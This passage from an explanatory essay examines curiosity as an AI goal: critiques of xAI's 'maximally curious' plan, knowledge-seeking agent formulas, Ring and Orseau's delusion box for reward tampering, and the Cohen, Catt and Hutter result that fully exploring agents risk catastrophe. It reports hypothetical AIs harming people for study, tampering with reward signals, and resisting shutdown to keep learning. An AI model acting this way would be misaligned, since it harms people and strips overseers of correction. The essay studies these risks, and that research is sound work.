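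The experiment would be hard to run well. An agent that follows a rule of investigating oddities might pay out of caution, so the experimenter would have to convince it that the answer was useless. The allowance would also have to matter to the agent, unlike the imaginary bonus in one of Wang and colleagues' questions. And a language model might pay because its prompt or training had given it the character of a curious assistant, so the experimenter should repeat the offer under several characters and raise the price until the agent refuses. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more capable agents should be less willing to pay because they are better at recognising useless information. If training turns a rewarded habit into a final value, the agents should keep paying even when they correctly say that the answer won't help with their work.

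### Would a curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and would prefer Earth to Mars for the same reason. He thought this was better than programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to have a particular moral character might develop the opposite one.

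The writer Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares Musk's unease about programming one culture's values into an AI, but argues that the plan would be dangerous if it worked. Many scientists find fruit flies interesting, but their interest rarely benefits the flies. An AI that found people interesting might make half of them suffer so that it could compare them with the rest. It might dissect a few thousand to learn the basic principles, then study simulated people, which it could vary as it liked. It might also decide that an invented intelligent species was more interesting and replace us with it.

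Alexander adds that interest fades as knowledge grows. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then moved on to other experiments once they found out. Suppose an AI would gain 100 units of knowledge from leaving humanity alone for a century, with the gain halving each century after that, but could always gain 10 units per century by using the Earth's matter for something else, such as a giant particle accelerator. It would leave us alone for four centuries and then take the planet apart, because a fifth century would bring only 6.25 units. People would be safe only if leaving them free always taught the AI more than anything else it could do with the same resources.

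Soares likewise argues that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this argument to Musk's related aim of "truth-seeking" AI. They expect that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

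The particular futures in these replies are speculation, but the central point is hard to avoid. An interesting thing is valuable to study, and those who study a thing often confine it, alter it or cut it open. The replies are a weaker objection to a milder plan, in which an AI wants knowledge but cares more about people. Alexander doesn't object to an AI having the goal of understanding the universe, as long as we don't rely on that goal alone to keep us safe. But then the AI's concern for people would be what protects them, and it would have to overrule the AI's curiosity when the two conflict. Byrnes gives the example of an AI deciding whether to save a person from a burning house. He wouldn't want it to feel torn because it was also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire.

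An AI with purely instrumental curiosity would be no more likely to keep us around because it found us interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with a billion galaxies that wants only to consume tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, but it would have no lasting interest in anything it found. Once further trials no longer promised a noticeable improvement, it would keep making its best cheesecake until the end of time.

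### Could developers make an AI curious in the right way?

Alexander's other objection is that developers couldn't reliably give an AI this goal. They would reward it for acting curious and penalise it for acting incurious, and many different goals would fit the same rewards. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons, exactly as its developers hoped. Its goal might be any of the following:

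- To know where every atom in the solar system is. An empty solar system would satisfy this completely, so a powerful enough AI might destroy everything in it.
- To know about everything that exists now. Such an AI might forbid people to have children, who would only add to what it had to learn.
- To be surrounded by complexity, measured in a way that counts random noise as more complex than people. It might then replace people with noise.

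Yudkowsky and Soares cite an incident with xAI's chatbot Grok as a sign of how little control developers have. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and it then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that instructions can have unintended effects, but it is weak evidence about what an AI trained from the start to be curious would value, because xAI was adjusting how an existing chatbot answered questions.

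A mistake of this kind would matter less if people could correct it. Alexander recommends building AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and later order it to stop. An AI whose deepest goal was curiosity might have no reason to obey the order to stop. It might also be less useful for making later systems safe, since it could find insects more interesting than the problem its developers gave it.

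### Agents whose only goal is information

Mathematicians have worked out what an agent with no goal except knowledge would do. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it exactly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaced the reward with a goal of exploring the world as well as possible, so the agent would need no teacher.

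The first version had a flaw. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls it "entropy-seeking" and gives its goal, in simplified form, as:

V = −Σₑ ξ(e | h) · log₂ ξ(e | h)

Here *h* is everything the agent has seen, *e* is what it might see next if it follows a given plan, and ξ is its prediction, averaged over all the environments it considers possible. The formula gives the agent's expected surprise, so it has the noisy TV problem, as Laurent Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

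Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected the flaw by making information gain the goal:

V = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σₑ ν(e | h) · log₂ [ ν(e | h) / ξ(e | h) ]

Here ν is one possible environment, w(ν | h) is the probability the agent gives it, and ν(e | h) is the probability of observation e in that environment. The logarithm is zero when e is equally probable in every environment, so the agent values only observations that help it tell environments apart. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, where it would have little left to discover.

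This definition deals with two of the goals Alexander feared. Noise provides no information, so the agent has no reason to replace people with it. An emptied solar system would be easy to predict, but Orseau explains in the interview that the agent does not value making its future predictable. It wants to learn and would learn nothing from watching empty space.

The definition does not rule out dissection or control groups, because those would provide real information. The formula has no term for people, so an agent that followed it would treat a harmful experiment and a harmless one alike if it expected to learn the same amount from each.

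### Why knowledge is hard to fake

The knowledge-seeking agent does have one unusual safety property. An agent that wants reward may discover that it can tamper with the signal instead of doing its job. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. They compared four ideal agents:

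- One that wants reward uses the box to give itself the maximum reward.
- One that wants to reach a goal uses it to show itself the observations that success would produce.
- One that wants its predictions to be right uses it to show itself something easy to predict.
- One that wants knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it already knows what it told the box to display.

For the reward-seeking agent, they work out how sure it must be that the box exists before it is bound to use it:

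P(box) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will turn to the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind to use for artificial general intelligence, in the sense that it would do what its designers specified. They support most of their results with arguments rather than formal proofs. Their agent also tries to stay alive, since it can't learn if something deletes or rewrites its program. The same goal that keeps it from deceiving itself would therefore give it a reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off before it had finished learning.

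### The danger of trying everything

An agent that explores an unfamiliar world may do something it can't undo. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to any earlier state, so that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and examined agents that are certain to learn the best behaviour eventually, whatever environment they are in:

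V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on

V*(h) is the highest expected reward that any strategy could earn from the agent's present position, and V(h) is what the agent's own strategy earns. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the difference between the two shrinks to zero over time in every environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is lower than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as any strategy could from there.

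They prove that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times and nothing good has happened. Its observations are still consistent with a world in which an eleventh press brings maximum reward forever. If the agent were in that world and never pressed again, it would fall short of the best strategy forever. So it has to press again, and the same is true after the eleventh press and the thousandth. The argument covers any sequence of actions that a program could produce, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

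Some of those sequences may be deadly. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An agent that runs a 1% risk of destruction per attempt has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Since the number of attempts has no limit, the agent will almost surely be destroyed unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can find no way to destroy itself must have lost most of its powers. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximum reward forever, but the known agents of this type end up destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

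One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity, but he thought flight unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

Cohen and colleagues focus on the agent's destruction, but their theorem covers any event, so in the long run such an agent is as dangerous to others as it is to itself. If the event is a disaster for people, the agent will eventually either cause or allow it, or lose the ability to bring it about.

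The theorem gives no timescale, and the disaster might come long after people had stopped using the agent. It also applies only to agents that are certain to become optimal everywhere, and AIXI, which has no such guarantee, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 at first and may earn 1 from some unknown time onwards. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward will ever come. At the start, trying the uncertain action raises its expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the reward will never come. Another attempt would then lower its expected average to 0.46 or less, so it never tries that action again.

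An agent that seeks information only as a means to reward stops exploring when the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk. It may never find a better reward, but it may also never take a fatal risk. An agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake will avoid a trap it recognises, but it can be caught by one that looks like any other unexplored place. Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues examined explore by maximising information gain, and the theorem applies to both.

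### Safer ways to explore

Giving up curiosity altogether would also be risky, because an incurious agent may not find its mistakes. One agent on the island discovered that it hadn't really been juggling only because it ran a longer test that nobody had requested. Curiosity about people's wishes could be even more valuable. For example, asking a user before deleting old files can reveal a mistake in time to prevent it, just as testing a repair before submitting it can.

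But an agent will ask only if it has enough doubt. Suppose that a correct deletion earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 500 and asking deducts 1, and that the agent is 99.9% sure the user wants the files deleted. It expects to gain half a point by deleting them and nothing by asking first, so it won't ask. If judgements like this are right only 95% of the time, it will lose about 24 points on average. A habit of checking beliefs that seem settled would prevent most of that loss. An ordinary curiosity drive might not help, since it draws an agent towards things it knows it can't predict. The agent must also care about fulfilling the user's wishes, because someone planning a fraud also has good reason to learn what people want.

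Researchers have proposed several ways to let an agent explore while limiting harm. Cohen and colleagues list simulation, which developers already use for driving, and rules that restrict an agent to actions it can probably reverse. Both would suit a code agent working on a saved copy of a program. They are less useful when a simulation leaves out something important or the agent can't tell which actions are reversible. Other methods have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations, or let a human teacher block dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would go further and leave every experiment to people.

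Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's way of acting if it let the mentor take over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, under certain conditions, and that it hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

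A mentor who takes actions may offer more protection than one who only blocks an agent's bad proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person might never think of some long, complicated sequence of actions, and might also fail to see the danger if an agent proposed it. Mentee avoids such sequences when exploring because its mentor would not try them. But it gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best strategy, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor it learns from.
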